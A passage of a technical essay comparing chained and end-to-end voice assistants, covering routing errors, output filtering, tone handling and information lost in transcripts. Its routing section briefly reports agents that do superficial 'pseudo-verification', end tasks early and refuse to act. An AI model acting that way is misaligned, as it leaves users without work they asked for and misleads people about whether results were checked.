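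An end-to-end model has no exact equivalent of the edited transcript. Changing "Neath" to "Leeds" in GPT-Live's stored text would not change the audio the voice model had already received. Someone with access to a model's weights could steer its internal vectors, but that shifts the model's general tendencies and isn't a practical way to replace one place name.

The traveller could say "No, Leeds." This is quicker than editing text and needs no screen, but it works only if the model understands the correction and acts on it. The application could also send GPT-Live a note that the traveller means Leeds. According to OpenAI's *Managing GPT-Live sessions*, the system confirms that it has delivered the note, but the model may reply before using all of it.

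In this example, however, GPT-Live would need a second model anyway, because it doesn't accept images. The application would send the photograph to that model, which would describe the board in text. OpenAI offers a mode in which developers run the second model themselves. Their program prepares each request and decides which results to pass on, so it could replace "Neath" with "Leeds" before the second model read the board, or correct a misread platform number before GPT-Live said it. GPT-Live would then be easiest to correct where it exchanges text with the other model.

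A correction can also arrive after the system has acted. OpenAI describes a caller who asks for an appointment on Thursday and then changes it to Friday. The application should record Friday as the current request, cancel any confirmation the caller gave for Thursday, and give the request a new version number. If a result for Thursday arrives later, the program discards it because its version number is old. This stops the assistant from announcing an outdated result, but it can't undo a booking that has already gone through. The application therefore has to check for one before it tries again. These rules work equally well with either design because they concern the booking record, not how the model processes speech.

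### Checking a reply before anyone hears it

A chain's clearest advantage is in filtering. The full reply is available as text before the synthesiser speaks, so a developer can hold it until it passes a check. Xie and colleagues' system also finishes the text before it starts the speech. They don't describe a content filter, but a developer could add one between the generator and the synthesiser without changing either model.

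GPT-Live starts talking before its answer is complete. OpenAI suggests that most applications monitor the transcripts during the conversation and intervene when something goes wrong. An application can then block an action or redirect the assistant, but it can't take back words the user has already heard.

Developers who must check everything before it plays can hold the audio in the player. The application collects a stretch of speech with its transcript, checks it, and plays it only if it passes. If the check fails or takes too long, or the transcript doesn't arrive, the application discards the speech and uses a safe fallback.

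This can be as strict as a filter in a chain, but holding the audio adds delay, which undermines one of the main reasons to use GPT-Live. The discarded words also remain in the model's context, so it may continue as though it had said them. And because a pause doesn't reliably mark the end of an answer, a developer who wants to check whole answers needs another way to tell when one is complete.

In both designs, code can ensure that users hear only approved speech, but it can't ensure that the approval is right. The check is often another language model, which OpenAI suggests should be small and fast enough to keep up. Safety training inside the voice model has the same weakness. OpenAI reports the effects of this training as scores. On a test of emotional reliance, for example, GPT-Live-1 scored 0.82, down from 0.88, though the difference wasn't statistically significant. A developer can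 use such scores to decide whether a separate filter is worth the delay, but not to rule out a bad reply.

### Changing tone and manner

An end-to-end model should have the advantage in controlling tone, because it produces the sound itself. OpenAI lets developers set GPT-Live-1's tone, pace and conversational style through its system prompt, but these instructions only work if the model follows them. Developers choose the voice in a separate setting at the start of a session, and it stays fixed until the next one.

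He et al. tested a simple case by asking each system to whisper. They judged the audio, so a system that said "I'll whisper" in a normal voice would fail. Gemini Live whispered in eight of ten cases, GPT-Live and GPT-Realtime in two each, and the cascade in none. When users whispered, only two of 35 replies across all seven systems were noticeably quieter than usual.

The cascade's failure may have been easy to fix. He and colleagues used the same speech synthesiser for the cascade's voice and for the recorded users, and they produced the users' whispers by adding style directions to the synthesiser's prompt. It could evidently take such directions, but the cascade's text model had apparently not passed any on. A developer could add a control token for whispering and have the router translate it into a style direction. Code would ensure that the direction reached the synthesiser, but the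 controller would still have to recognise when the user wanted a whisper.

The systems followed instructions to stay quiet more often than instructions to interrupt. He and colleagues asked them to stay quiet while a user thought aloud, then answer once the user asked for help. The three commercial models passed seven or eight of ten such tests. The cascade passed all ten, but only because it received each of the user's turns whole and so could not speak too early. When told to interrupt the user to correct a grammatical mistake, every system failed every time, even when the test allowed a full second for the correction.

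A prompt is also not enough to guarantee exact wording. Some companies must read out a fixed statement, for example that they may record the call. A chain can send that statement straight to the synthesiser, bypassing the language model. With GPT-Live, the application can instruct the model to say the statement word for word, but OpenAI tells developers to check the audio before they count it as delivered. For guaranteed wording, OpenAI recommends playing a recording and controlling GPT-Live's own output while it plays.

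## Where routing goes wrong

An orchestrated assistant can give a wrong answer even when each of its models works as well as it does alone. The controller may not call the right expert, or the generator may get a description that doesn't answer the user's question. Code can check the form of each step, but most of these mistakes pass that check. The system can mishandle the traveller's question about the Leeds train in six ways between the microphone and the reply.

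### From the question to the expert

The earliest failure occurs when the controller doesn't call a model it needs. For example, given the question "Which platform does the Leeds train leave from?", it outputs S.speak instead of S.need_vision. The router accepts S.speak because it is a valid token, and the generator writes a reply without any description of the board. The generator may output a statement that the platform is unknown, or it may name a likely one. Ambiguous requests increase the risk. Xie and colleagues' system responds to these by listening for more or replying from text alone, and a text-only reply is a missed call whenever the answer was in the picture.

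Language models often leave out calls they need. *Enhancing Tool Calling in LLMs with the International Tool Calling Dataset* (2026) classifies the mistakes models make when choosing software tools. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a smaller relative of Xie and colleagues' controller, omitting a required tool made up 73% of the selection errors. Calling a nonexistent tool made up 22%, and calling an unnecessary one 5%. These percentages don't show how often the model made selection errors overall.

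A developer could respond by encouraging the controller to call experts more often. In *VTC-Bench* (2026), which tests chains of visual tools, the models that called tools more tended to pass more tasks, although better models may just use tools more. But *With Tools or Because of Tools?* (2026) compares multimodal agents' answers with those of a reference model that had no tools, and finds that most calls were on questions the reference model already answered correctly. Many of the other calls failed to correct a wrong answer.

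Unlike those agents, Xie and colleagues' text generator can't examine the picture directly, so a missed call in their system is probably much more harmful than an unnecessary one, which mostly wastes time.

The controller may also call the wrong expert. If the traveller films the platform and asks what the announcement said, the controller might call the vision expert and get a good description of people looking up at a board. *Don't Adapt Small Language Models for Tools* (2025) distinguishes three versions of this error: inventing a tool name, confusing two similar tools (sending a text message instead of an email, for example), and choosing a tool unrelated to the request. A closed list of tokens prevents invented names from running anything, but it doesn't prevent the other two errors, because both produce valid requests.

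When the selection is hard, most failures can start with a wrong choice. *ToolWeaver* (2026) classifies the first error in each failed run of a system that picks from a very large collection of tools. Choosing the wrong tool was the first error in 71% of failures in the simplest setting and 95% in the hardest. Xie and colleagues' controller chooses from only a handful of tokens, so its task is much easier.

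Prompting a model to refuse less often may make it choose the wrong tool more often, and vice versa. The error analysis in *Benchmarking LLM Tool-Use in the Wild* (2026) reports refusals to act at 24.6% and wrong tool choices at 8.0% for Gemini-2.0-Thinking, compared with 3.7% and 24.1% for Grok-4. Both models are old now, but a developer who prompts a controller that often refuses to act more readily should still expect some wrong tool choices as a result.

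Even the right expert can fail if the question it receives is incomplete or wrong. Suppose the traveller walks to another part of the station, photographs a second board and asks, "And on this one?" If the router sends the expert only those words and the new photograph, nothing in the input shows that the question is about Leeds. Some controllers, including Orchestra-o1's, write the sub-question themselves, which lets them add "Leeds" back but also means they can insert the wrong city.

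*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar breakdown between two agents that had to log in to a phone service. One had access to the required username format but didn't pass it on, and the supervising agent never asked. The supervisor gave up after several failed attempts. Failure to ask for clarification made up 6.8% of the failures that Cemri and colleagues classified.

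### Reusing a description written for another question

Xie and colleagues' garden example from August 2025 contains a subtler problem. When the user asks how many roses there are, the system answers from a description the expert wrote for an earlier question about which flowers were blooming.

The expert could easily have returned "roses and tulips in full bloom", which fully answers the earlier question but includes no count. The 2026 version's router would still reuse this text, because its rule checks only whether a description exists. The generator would then have to state that the number is missing or make one up.

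Nothing has malfunctioned here. The expert answered its question correctly and the router followed its rule, yet the user may hear an invented number.

Exact keys stop the system from applying one photograph's description to another, and a new photograph of the departure board triggers a new call. But if the traveller asks twenty minutes later whether the train is "still" leaving from platform 9, without taking another photograph, the system answers from the old one.

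A developer could add the question to the key, so that the router reuses a description only when the same question is repeated. That would fix the rose count, but people rarely repeat a question word for word, so the system would lose most of the benefit of reuse. A very detailed first description from the expert would cover more follow-up questions, though never all of them. Alternatively, a language model could judge whether the stored text answers the new question. I think this is the most promising option, but it makes the system depend on another judgement that can be wrong.

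Reuse also changes how errors are distributed. Suppose the expert misreads a detail in one photograph out of ten, and a user asks three questions that depend on that detail. If each question triggered a new call and the errors were independent, the probabilities would be:

> at least one answer affected = 1 − 0.9³ ≈ 27%
>
> all three answers affected = 0.1³ = 0.1%

With one stored description, both probabilities are 10%. The user is less likely to meet an error at all, but a user who does meet one will get it every time. Asking again is then useless as a check. (In practice, an expert that misreads a picture once will often misread it again, so the real difference is smaller.)

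Xie and colleagues measured accuracy and reuse over three rounds of questions.

| Round | Accuracy | Reuse of stored results |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66.7% | 0% |
| 2 | 69.2% | 96.2% |
| 3 | 64.3% | 88.3% |

These results don't show whether reuse helped or hurt. Accuracy was highest in the round with the most reuse and lowest in the next round, which also relied heavily on stored results. The questions may have been harder in some rounds than others.

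### Accepting an error and stopping too soon

If the vision expert misreads platform 9 as platform 6, the generator gets no sign that the digit was blurred, so it will probably repeat the mistake without flagging any doubt.

*TOBench* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a small misreading that later steps preserved. An agent running on Gemini 3 Pro had to work out a wedding budget from a sketch of the seating plan, leaving out one cancelled table and its chairs. It counted 28 chairs instead of 27. The spreadsheet used proper formulas, as the user had asked, and these carried the extra chair into the total, so checking only the arithmetic would not have revealed the error.

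The system can also make a mistake when it combines two results. Another agent in the same study failed to line up a speech transcript with its video and took its evidence from the wrong frames, an error that even a perfect transcript would not have prevented.

Later steps may also make weak evidence look stronger. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a sequence of agents that produced a confident probability although no later agent had checked whether the earlier ones had supplied substantial evidence. *MAESTRO* (2026) notes that failed runs in such systems often finish without an error signal. "Platform 6" is an ordinary output, so an engineer who searches the log for errors won't find it.

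The last of the six failures is stopping too early. In a single pass, Xie and colleagues' published algorithm calls the experts that the controller requested, writes the reply and ends the turn. No step checks whether the evidence is sufficient. If someone's head hides the platform column in the photograph, the expert might report only that a Leeds train leaves at 10:15. A system with such a check could then ask for another photograph, but this one goes straight to the generator.

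In Cemri and colleagues' study, 6.2% of the failures came from ending a task too early and another 9.1% from incorrect verification. In one case, a verifying agent checked that a chess program written by other agents compiled, but not that it followed the rules of chess. Liu and colleagues call a similar mistake "pseudo-verification", as when an agent confirms that an image file exists but never looks at the image. One of their agents made a set of slides, skipped the visual check and left elements of the layout overlapping.

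Checking and retrying helps only if the model can perceive what is wrong. Liu and colleagues asked an agent running on Qwen3.5-Plus to place two signatures on a lease. It adjusted them from its fifth turn to its fortieth, but the landlord's signature still covered the printed labels and the tenant's was far from its line.

### What valid output measures

Xie and colleagues measured reliability by counting how often the controller's output passed the router's format check. They compared their untrained controller with one they had fine-tuned for routing.

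| Test | Queries | Valid output, untrained controller | Valid output, fine-tuned controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video-MME | 2,700 | 2,679 (99.2%) | 2,692 (99.7%) |
| WorldSense | 3,172 | 3,144 (99.1%) | 3,136 (98.9%) |

Across both tests, the untrained controller produced 49 invalid outputs and the fine-tuned one 44, out of 5,872. This is good evidence that a prompt alone can make a controller follow the protocol. Shen and colleagues complained in 2023 that controllers often ignored instructions. With a short list of tokens, this problem has almost disappeared.

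*The Tool Decathlon* (2025) reports that, for most models, more tool-call errors were associated with lower task success. In Xie and colleagues' system, an invalid output stops the router from calling any expert, so it has the same effect as a missed call.

But the test counts any well-formed token as a success, even if it is the wrong choice. The controller would have scored 100% on Video-MME if it had answered every question with S.speak. It would also have scored 100% by requesting vision every time, which would usually have been the right choice because all the questions are about videos. Neither test includes many requests that need no expert, such as greetings, so they provide little evidence about whether the controller can tell when to call one.

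On WorldSense, more than 99% of the controller's outputs were valid, but the system answered 44.1% of the questions correctly. Much of that gap must come from the experts and the difficulty of the questions, and the published numbers don't separate those causes from bad routing.

Other multimodal tests show the same pattern. In *EgoBench* (2026), models had to use tools in response to first-person video. They followed the output format well and failed mainly because they misperceived the video or reasoned badly.

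*TOBench* shows in more detail how this changes as models get stronger. It has 100 tasks in customer service and creative work, and provides 324 tools for them. The best model tested completed 41% of the tasks and people completed 94%, though stronger models have come out since the test's release in May 2026. Weaker models often chose the wrong tool or gave a tool invalid settings. Stronger models made fewer of these mistakes, and a larger share of their failures came from misunderstanding the media or not checking the result. As controllers improve, a format check will therefore probably catch a smaller share of failures.

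### What routing adds to accuracy

It is easier to estimate whether the controller chooses well between experts, because Xie and colleagues report how each expert scored alone. On Video-MME, the 7-billion-parameter expert scored 56.62%, the 32-billion-parameter expert 62.39% and the 72-billion-parameter expert 65.74%.

When the system could use the two larger experts, it sent 45.6% of the questions to the 32-billion one and 54.4% to the 72-billion one. A system that split the questions in the same proportions at random would be expected to score:

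> 0.456 × 62.39 + 0.544 × 65.74 ≈ 64.2

Xie and colleagues' system scored 65.58, about 1.4 points above random routing (roughly 37 more correct answers out of 2,700) but slightly below the largest expert alone. The paper elsewhere gives a different split for Video-MME, 51.3% and 48.7%, which would put the random score at about 64. The same calculation works for two other combinations.

| Test and experts | Random routing | Actual system | Larger expert alone |
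|---|---|---|---|
| Video-MME, 7 and 32 billion | about 59.6 | 62.07 | 62.39 |
| Video-MME, 32 and 72 billion | about 64.2 | 65.58 | 65.74 |
| MMBench-EN, 32 and 72 billion | about 85.9 | 88.54 | 86.61 |

On Video-MME, sending every question to the larger expert would be at least as accurate as routing. The benefit of routing would be that it uses less compute. With the two larger experts, calls went to models averaging about 54 billion parameters instead of 72 billion, not counting the controller.

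Even the gain over random routing may not come from routing. The routed runs on Video-MME also used transcripts of the videos' speech, and the paper doesn't specify whether the experts had transcripts when they ran alone. In the August 2025 experiments, transcripts raised two vision models' scores by seven points or more, at least five times the gain over random routing. If only the routed system had transcripts, they could account for the whole improvement, and the choice of expert might even have been worse than random.

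The result on MMBench-EN is more favourable. The questions there are about still images, so speech transcripts can't explain it, and the system beat both experts, which we wouldn't expect from a random mixture of the two. One possible reason is that it chose the right expert for each question. Another is that the controller, memory and generator also affect the reply. Xie and colleagues don't report a run in which the experts were assigned at random and everything else stayed the same, so we can't tell these explanations apart.

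### How errors grow in larger systems

Most of the broader evidence comes from systems in which many language-model agents work together. Cemri and colleagues studied 1,642 records of runs from seven such systems and sorted the failures into 14 types in three groups: problems in the design of the system, misunderstandings between agents, and poor checking of the results. The tasks were mostly coding and mathematics, and the models are old, so how often each type occurs may not carry over to a current voice assistant.

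The groups carry over fairly well. A memory rule that ignores the question is a design problem, a vague request to the vision expert is a misunderstanding between parts, and a single pass with no test of the evidence is poor checking. All three can occur with strong models, so replacing the controller or an expert with a stronger one may not fix them.

Errors can also accumulate along a chain, because one agent's output becomes the next one's input. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) points out that an error nobody checks can travel all the way down. In the simplest model, each of n steps is correct with probability p, the errors are independent and no later step repairs an earlier one. The probability that everything is correct is then:

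> P = pⁿ

If each step independently has a 95% chance of being correct, a chain of four steps is entirely correct about 81% of the time, and a chain of twenty about 36%. These estimates are too low for systems whose later steps catch mistakes, but they can also be too high. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) warns that feedback between agents can amplify failures, and that interaction can produce new ones.

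Xie and colleagues' system keeps its chains short, but errors can still spread through its memory. Checking each component separately wouldn't remove this risk. *The Ineliminable Anchor* notes that accidents can arise even when every component works as designed, and the invented rose count would be a small example.

### ChatGPT's automatic switching

The most widely used example of automatic routing is in ChatGPT. With GPT-5, launched in August 2025, OpenAI introduced a system that chose between a fast model and a slower one that reasons for longer. This is closer to Xie and colleagues' choice between a 32-billion and a 72-billion-parameter expert than to the choice between vision and speech. If the system sends a hard question to the fast model, the user gets a worse answer and may not realise a better one was available.

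*GPT-5's model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2025) reported strong complaints within a week of GPT-5's launch. OpenAI then let users choose between Auto, Fast and Thinking modes and brought back the older GPT-4o, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT users can now toggle Auto, Fast, and Thinking modes*. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, still expected most people to want Auto.

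On 11 December 2025, OpenAI removed automatic switching to the reasoning model for users of its free plan and its cheaper Go plan, and made GPT-5.2 Instant their default. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* described this as a way to save money, while The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* suggested that most users didn't want to wait for slower answers. These explanations could both be true, and neither depends on how often the system chose the wrong model, so the removal isn't good evidence that it chose badly.

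Accuracy isn't the only thing people want from a router. A question may be hard enough to justify the slower model, but the user may still prefer a quick answer. Xie and colleagues' controller has a similar problem in conversation, because no token in its list represents how long the user is willing to wait.

By GPT-5.4, ChatGPT offered Instant and Thinking as separate choices, but users could still turn on the old Auto function under "Configure", The Decoder reported. According to an OpenAI help page from the GPT-5.5 period, users who select Thinking always see a trace of the reasoning. When ChatGPT switches a request from Instant to Thinking, however, the trace may not appear if the reasoning is brief. Users therefore can't always tell from the screen whether Thinking handled a request, though OpenAI's servers presumably record it.

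Another OpenAI help page describes a setting that lets certain business customers have Auto use a smaller reasoning model, Thinking mini. An operator can enforce this kind of model choice in code, but the setting doesn't affect whether the system correctly identifies which questions need reasoning.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* still lists Instant and Thinking for ordinary chat with GPT-6.2, and someone who gets a poor answer from Instant can switch to Thinking and ask again. OpenAI is extending automatic model choice to its always-on agents, called Dots. In November, *ChatGPT Dots are getting smarter* (Sood, 2026) reported that Dots will pick a model for each task and may use several to complete one. Because Dots work in the background, the user may notice a wrong choice only after later steps have built on it.

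## What is lost when images and sound become text

An orchestrated system can call all the right experts and still give the generator too little information. Suppose the traveller looks up at the departure board and says, "Great, right on time." The recogniser gets every word right, but the transcript leaves out tone of voice, so it would be the same whether the traveller was delighted or being sarcastic about a train that was forty minutes late. ChatGPT's first voice feature lost tone in the same way.

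*Evaluation of Audio Language Models for Fairness, Safety, and Security* (2026) calls cascades "inherently lossy" for this reason. How much the loss matters depends on what the system has to infer.

### Measuring the loss

Let A be the audio, T the transcript and Y the right answer. The mutual information I(A;Y) is the amount by which the audio reduces uncertainty about the answer, measured in bits. One bit is enough to settle a question with two equally likely answers. The loss for a particular task is then:

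> loss = I(A; Y) − I(T; Y)

Suppose that half the travellers who say "Great, right on time" mean it and half are being sarcastic, and the system has to tell which. The transcript is the same in both cases, so I(T;Y) is zero. Suppose also that a good listener can tell from the tone 90% of the time, and makes both kinds of mistake equally often. The tone then provides:

> I(A; Y) = 1 + 0.9 log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.53 bits

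The transcript loses all 0.53 bits. If the traveller instead asks which platform the Leeds train leaves from, the loss is zero because a correct transcript contains everything in the audio that is relevant to the answer.

*The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (Billa, 2026) gives this formula and calls a task "text-sufficient" when the loss is close to zero. The loss can't be negative, because the recogniser has only the audio to work from. But it describes what an ideal listener would lose, and a real model may extract much less from the audio. If an end-to-end model ignores tone, for example, losing the tone in a transcript doesn't make its answers worse.

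### End-to-end models that behave like cascades

Billa tested how often end-to-end speech models give the same answers as a cascade. For each of three open speech models, Billa built a cascade from the speech recogniser Whisper and the language model on which the speech model was based. Without this matched backbone, a difference in reasoning could be mistaken for a difference in how the systems process speech. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash is closed, so Billa could compare it only with an unmatched cascade.

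Four of the six tasks depend mainly on words: answering factual questions, sorting news by topic, judging whether a sentence is positive or negative, and answering common-sense questions. Synthetic voices read the text for these tasks aloud. In the other two, the models identify a speaker's emotion or detect sarcasm in television recordings.

Two systems can get the same score by answering different questions correctly, so Billa compared individual answers. The table uses Cohen's kappa, which is 1 when two systems always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than expected by chance.

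| Task | Ultravox and its matched cascade | Qwen2-Audio and its matched cascade |
|---|---|---|
| News topics | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| Positive or negative | 0.75 | 0.54 |
| Emotion | 0.52 | 0.30 |
| Sarcasm | 0.55 | 0.05 |

Ultravox was almost indistinguishable from its cascade on news topics, with an agreement of 0.93. That is about as high as one could expect, since two cascades that differed only in the size of their recogniser agreed at 0.93 to 0.98 on the word-based tasks. When Ultravox and its cascade were both wrong, they chose the same wrong topic 96% of the time. The transcription was correct in 81% of these shared errors. For example, both systems classified a story about Cisco and Microsoft as business instead of technology, which is a reasoning error unrelated to sound.

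On common-sense questions, Ultravox's agreement with a cascade rose from 0.65 to 0.78 when the cascade used the same backbone language model as Ultravox. Without that match, researchers could have wrongly attributed the 0.13 difference to how Ultravox handles audio.

The end-to-end models agreed less with their cascades on emotion and sarcasm, as we would expect if they were using tone. But a model can differ from a cascade without being better. Qwen2-Audio hardly agreed with its cascade on sarcasm, and it got only 52.8% of the clips right, when guessing gives about 50%.

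Gemini scored 68.1% on sarcasm, against 60.0% for the strongest cascade. This is the best sign in the study that direct access to sound helps, though Gemini may simply have had a better language model. The gain in information is also small. If the mistakes fall equally on sincere and sarcastic clips, 60% accuracy corresponds to about 0.03 bits per clip and 68% to about 0.10. On emotion, Gemini and the cascade were nearly level, at 51.9% and 51.8%.

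The cascades coped better with noise than the end-to-end models. When Billa added background chatter as loud as the speaker, the strongest cascade lost between 0.5 and 4.2 percentage points on the word-based tasks. The end-to-end models lost between 3.9 and 12.7 on the sentiment and common-sense tests. Gemini went from 2.0 points ahead of the cascade on sentiment to 5.6 behind. This may be due more to the speech recogniser than to cascades in general, because Whisper was trained on 680,000 hours of varied recordings. It is still a practical advantage for an assistant used somewhere noisy, such as a railway station.

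These models are no longer current, but some newer ones also show parity on word-based tasks. *Benchmarking LLMs on the Massive Sound Embedding Benchmark (MSEB)* (2026) reports that Gemini 2.5 and Gemini 3 Flash performed about as well from audio as from transcripts, while GPT-4o-mini's audio version did worse than a cascade.

### Finding a transcript inside the network

Billa then used the logit lens to look for an explanation inside Ultravox and Qwen2-Audio. A language model's last calculation turns its final internal vectors into words. The logit lens applies the same calculation to vectors from the middle of the network to find which words they are closest to. It needs access to the model's weights but no extra training.

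Almost none of the words recovered in this way from Ultravox's early layers appeared in the transcript. By the last layer Billa examined, 34% did. For a recording that contained "House of Commons on April 27th 1992", the lens recovered "the House of Commons in July". The words recovered from Qwen2-Audio were more fragmented and came in several languages, and at most 23% of them matched the transcript.

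To test whether the words recovered from Ultravox play a part in its answers, Billa gave them to a separate copy of Llama, the language model inside Ultravox, and compared the answers. On news topics, agreement with Ultravox was 0.94, slightly higher than the cascade with a real recogniser achieved. A few words such as "football" or "stocks" are enough to identify a topic. Agreement was only 0.14 on sentiment, probably because one missing "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning, and 0.25 on common-sense questions.

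Another test, concept erasure, removes information from the model while it runs. A method called LEACE deletes the directions in the model's internal vectors that a linear predictor could use to recover a chosen property. If the model relies on that property, its accuracy should fall. Deleting the same number of random directions shows how much accuracy would fall from deletion alone. The table gives Ultravox's accuracy.

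| Information removed | News topics | Positive or negative | Emotion | Sarcasm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.9% | 86.1% | 40.8% | 57.2% |
| Text | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| Random directions, as many as for text | 78.9% | 84.6% | 18.9% | 51.2% |
| Pitch and loudness | 70.0% | 70.4% | 37.7% | 53.2% |

Billa concludes that the models need their internal text representations. The contrast with random deletion supports this, but the scores of zero raise doubts. Someone guessing between "positive" and "negative" would be right about half the time, so a score of zero means the model had stopped giving usable answers. LEACE was also active while the model wrote its reply, so it may have damaged the model's ability to write as well as its representation of what the speaker had said.

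Even so, the experiments are good evidence that Ultravox forms something like a transcript on the way to its answers. That weakens the argument for end-to-end models, since a model that mostly relies on words gains little from receiving the sound. It also weakens the objection that these models are opaque, because an engineer with the weights can look for the words. But the recovered text is much rougher than the transcript in a routing record. Only a third of its words are correct, so it would be a poor way to check whether the model had registered "Leeds" or "Neath".

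### Tone that a model detects but doesn't use

The last row of the table suggests that Ultravox made little use of pitch and loudness for the tasks where they should matter most. Removing them lowered scores by only about three points on emotion and four on sarcasm. The larger drops on news and sentiment may come from quirks of the synthetic voices. The information did reach the model, since simple predictors could recover pitch and loudness from its final layers.

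Peng and Nuchged (2026), in *Represented but Ignored*, examined this gap in four other audio models, including Qwen2.5-Omni. They used recordings in which the same speaker says the same or nearly the same words in different ways, for instance as a question and as a statement, or happily and sadly. They measured each model's success at naming the difference with only the transcript, with the transcript and a written note about the delivery, and with the audio. They then calculated how much of the benefit of the written note the audio provided:

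> share recovered = (audio − transcript alone) ÷ (transcript with note − transcript alone)

In telling questions from statements, three of the models recovered only 30% to 36%. The fourth, DeSTA2.5, recovered nothing because it answered "statement" for every clip, even though its internal vectors separated the two perfectly. The right category was readable inside the model in eight of the eleven combinations of model and test, but in seven of those eight, the model's answers did not fully reflect it.

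Peng and Nuchged also steered the models' internal vectors. Steering towards "angry" raised the share of angry clips that Qwen2.5-Omni identified from 37% to 100%, but strong enough steering also made models label some neutral clips as angry. The experiment shows that the signal can affect the answer, but it doesn't provide a way to make the model use the audio correctly.

Converting speech to text loses tone, but many end-to-end models also discard much of it later. Billa suggests training these models on pairs of recordings with the same words but different delivery, so that they can't get the right answer from the words alone.

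### The same words with a different sound

*Almost Human, Except When It Matters* (Mangla, 2026) examines whether stronger models have closed this gap. It tested 28 systems in September 2026 on calls in which the sound changes what an agent should do. Each of the 183 scenarios keeps the words fixed and changes only the sound, and the agent has to choose an action from a list. In one, a customer agrees to have the electricity cut off on Friday while a medical monitor beeps in the background. Under the rules for utilities, the agent should stop the disconnection.

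The comparison is well matched, because 23 of the systems can also read the exact transcript as text. Each system therefore serves as its own control. Mangla also ran a cascade, whose language model never receives sound, to correct for effects of transcription such as a misheard number:

> gain from sound = (audio score − own transcript score) − (the same difference for the cascade)

Only 11 of the 23 systems had a gain clearly above zero. On the calls where the sound mattered, the median score of all 28 systems was 0.34 out of 1, the same as the cascade's. About 20 volunteers scored 0.61 on the calls they answered. They hadn't read the agents' policies, but they knew that the caller's voice was important.

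The best systems usually detected the sound but sometimes still made the wrong decision. All four leading systems identified the medical monitor when asked what was audible, but three scheduled the disconnection. When a shopper answered a warranty offer with a sarcastic "Oh absolutely, add that on", all four identified the sarcasm but began signing the shopper up. Mangla estimates that perfect detection would raise the leading systems' scores by only 0.04, while perfect decisions after detection would raise them by 0.28.

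This is partly due to their instructions. On emotional calls, the four leading systems gained 0.33 from the sound when the policy stated what to do if a caller sounded a certain way, but nothing measurable when it didn't. A developer who chooses an end-to-end model for its sensitivity to tone should therefore also tell it how to respond to different tones.

A plain transcript is still not safe. Whisper's transcripts left out 35 of the 36 second voices in Mangla's recordings, such as someone coaching the caller, and 11 of the 13 background sounds. When the sound meant the caller should be protected, the cascade carried out the routine request 58% of the time, compared with 41% for the 28 systems together. A cascade cannot detect the monitor unless some component includes it in the text.

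### Writing the tone down

In an orchestrated system, the text can include more than the speaker's words. An audio expert could add "the speaker sounds sarcastic" to the transcript, which would reduce the loss in the formula to whatever the note left out.

In Mangla's experiments, text was no worse than sound when it included a good enough description of the caller's delivery. A language model given only text, including a sentence describing the delivery, acted correctly on 76% of the emotional calls whose policy left the rule unstated. No audio system exceeded 57% on those calls without help. Gemini 3.7 Flash did about as well on emotional calls with a transcript and a description (0.70) as with the audio and a description (0.66).

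But Mangla took these descriptions from the instructions used to generate the voices, so they were as accurate as possible. A real audio expert would have to produce its own descriptions. When Mangla replaced the ordinary recogniser with one that labels emotions and background sounds, the cascade's gain from sound was only 0.06.

Models also tend to write descriptions that are too mild. Gemini 3.7 Flash described one sobbing caller as "stressed and weary" and an abusive one as "frustrated" but civil. For 22 of the 30 notes that played down, denied or mislabelled the caller's state, the same model had picked the correct state from a list. Asking it to write a note before acting raised its score by just 0.03. An orchestrated system would have the same problem if its audio expert wrote "slightly unhappy" and the generator had no way to check.

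Wording matters less for facts than for emotion and sarcasm. Gemini 3.7 Flash acted correctly on nearly every call with a background sound or a second voice when it was told about the sound or voice in a word or two. With equally short labels for emotion and sarcasm, it acted correctly on 59% of calls, and a full sentence that included the intensity helped more. A developer could probably recover many background sounds with simple labels, but distress and sarcasm need better descriptions than current models write on their own.

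Some developers keep the speaker's tone by passing it separately as vectors. *Minimizing Modality Gap from the Input Side* (2026) describes a model that receives a transcript together with vectors for the speaker's delivery. Training the same model without those vectors hardly changed its accuracy on questions about meaning, but its accuracy on questions about the voice fell from 64.8% to 38.1%. People can still read the transcript, but the vectors are as hard to edit by hand as those in an end-to-end model.

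### What descriptions of video leave out

The same formula applies to pictures if A is the image and T is the expert's description. A photograph of the departure board contains hundreds of details. A description that gives only the Leeds train's platform is enough to answer a question about that platform, but not one about the York train. A description has to leave details out, whereas a transcript is meant to include every word.

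Xie and colleagues published their system's results on WorldSense by type of question, which gives some idea of what survives the conversion.

| Type of question | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Change in emotion | 60.42% |
| Causes of events | 57.62% |
| Where a sound comes from | 42.50% |
| Recognising sounds | 42.24% |
| Counting sounds | 34.44% |
| When something happens | 33.14% |
| Counting objects | 31.22% |
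| Counting actions | 23.03% |

The emotion result is surprising because tone of voice is the standard example of what text loses. But a video also contains faces, gestures and dialogue, and a vision expert can report that someone stops smiling. The result suggests that one kind of evidence can make up for the loss of another, but it doesn't show that the system captured tone. The score is also imprecise because it is based on only 96 questions.

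The system did worst at counting. One possible reason is that a description can mention that a man claps without saying how many times. Xie and colleagues instead attribute the poor results to the system sampling too few frames to catch fast events. If they are right, the claps were lost before anything was turned into text, so better descriptions wouldn't recover them.

Xie and colleagues process audio with Whisper-Small, a speech recogniser, and their vision experts receive no sound. A dog's bark from off screen would therefore probably never reach the generator. The system could still answer some questions about sounds from the picture or from what people say.

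The breakdown has no matching figures for an end-to-end model, so we can't tell how much of the weakness comes from using text. Overall, the orchestrated system was only about one point behind Qwen2.5-Omni. We would expect a wider gap if passing information as text lost most of what was useful, although the system's much larger experts may have hidden part of the loss.

Text can also add information. The gains from speech transcripts in Xie and colleagues' August 2025 experiments on Video-MME were largest for long videos.

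| Length of video | Qwen2-VL, pictures only | Gain from transcripts | LLaVA-Video, pictures only | Gain from transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 75.0% | +1.7 | 78.8% | +3.3 |
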